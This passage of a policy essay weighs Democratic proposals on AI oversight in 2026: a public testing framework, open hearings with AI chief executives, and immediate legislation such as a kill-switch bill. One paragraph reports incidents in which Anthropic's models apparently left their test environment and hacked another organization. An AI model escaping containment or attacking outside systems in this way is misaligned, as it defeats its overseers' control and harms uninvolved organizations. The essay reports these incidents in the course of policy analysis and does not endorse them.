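The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August came closest to arguing against a classified briefing, because they had asked for a mainly unclassified answer. According to Senator Schiff's office, they also wanted a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" so that companies and their customers could understand the rules.

One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, who sees more secret material than almost any other senator. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by his office, criticizes the administration's "opaque standards" for deciding whether a model threatens national security. If secret briefings were enough, Warner should have been one of the last senators to need a public answer.

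The senators argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving customers more reason to choose American models. Officials could have published the rules and kept the test questions secret.

Publication would also have let outside researchers look for gaps in the framework. For example, they could have checked whether it covered models that a company was using internally but had not released, a question senators might not think to ask.

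However, the text of a framework describes how officials are supposed to test models, but not how many they have tested, which companies have refused or what the tests found. It would also have answered only the first of Schumer's three questions. Senators would still have needed a closed session to hear, for example, what intelligence agencies knew about Chinese developers.

Publishing the framework first and holding the briefing a week or two later would probably have been best. Senators could have read the rules and discussed them with their staff and outside experts, then spent the briefing asking about the results instead of hearing officials explain how the framework worked.

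### Open hearings

Other Democrats wanted testimony in public. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas and 18 other House members urged Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They wanted the executives to answer questions under oath and the public to hear from independent experts.

Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on the companies. They cited the Hugging Face breach and three other incidents in which Anthropic's models had left their test environment and hacked another organization. Anthropic had taken months to notice. The members wanted to know what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent.

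A public hearing is a better way to answer those questions than a classified briefing. The companies knew what had happened, and most of the facts were not government secrets. An executive who lies under oath can face prosecution, and researchers who are watching can point out answers that are misleading but not false.

A public hearing with AI executives would have been a worse way to answer Schumer's questions, because they don't know how the government decides which chips China may buy. A committee could call officials instead, but they could decline to discuss secrets in public. Congress can solve this by holding an open hearing and then questioning the same officials behind closed doors, and Schumer could have asked for both.

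Open hearings also needed Republican help, because the committee chairs, who can schedule hearings themselves, were Republicans. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* slightly overstated Johnson's control when it said that only he could make the hearings happen. When the heads of the AI companies came to Washington in late September, they went to the White House.

### Legislating at once

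The most urgent demand came from House Democrats who thought Congress already knew enough to act. On 11 September, three days before Schumer's statement, Axios reported on a draft letter by Sam Liccardo of California. He wanted the House to "return to Washington immediately" and stay in session until Congress advanced bipartisan AI safeguards, instead of leaving for its pre-election recess. George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu had also signed the letter.

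Liccardo imagined a future history book called "Why Congress Slept", probably written by AI agents. Axios reported that members of both parties had suggested drastic action that week, so his proposal was not purely partisan.

By 16 September, 107 House Democrats had signed the letter, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). "We have legislative proposals ready," Trahan said. At a press conference that day, Don Beyer of Virginia and three colleagues, including Trahan and Lieu, said it was not enough for AI developers to audit themselves voluntarily.

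These members had a strong argument against waiting for a briefing. Congress had been studying AI since 2023, and the models had become far more capable in that time. If lawmakers wait until they understand a technology that is changing this fast, they may never act. A law could also require companies to report incidents, which would give officials information they did not have.

But the signers had not agreed on what to pass. In their letter, they mentioned several bills but left open whether Congress should choose one of them or something else. The bills included the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu had introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The AI Kill Switch Act would require every AI system to have some way for people to slow it or shut it down. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls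 on action* quotes the signers as writing that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need to act.

That disagreement was hard to ignore, because a bad law could do little good. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, doubted that a kill switch would work in the long run. The members might have answered that they could settle the details if Johnson kept them in Washington, and that Congress often agrees only when it faces a deadline.

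Johnson signaled on 16 September that the recess would go ahead. House Republicans had already played down the prospect of AI legislation that month, although one of them, Mike Simpson of Idaho, had insisted that "we're not leaving early", according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026). By 18 September the House had gone home early and would not return until after the election, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026).

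Immediate legislation could have achieved the most but was the least likely to happen. Even if the House had stayed and passed a bill, the bill would have needed the Senate's approval and probably Trump's signature. Schumer's briefing needed only the administration's cooperation and time on the Senate's schedule. Publishing the testing framework would have been easier still, since officials had finished it six weeks before he asked them to explain it.
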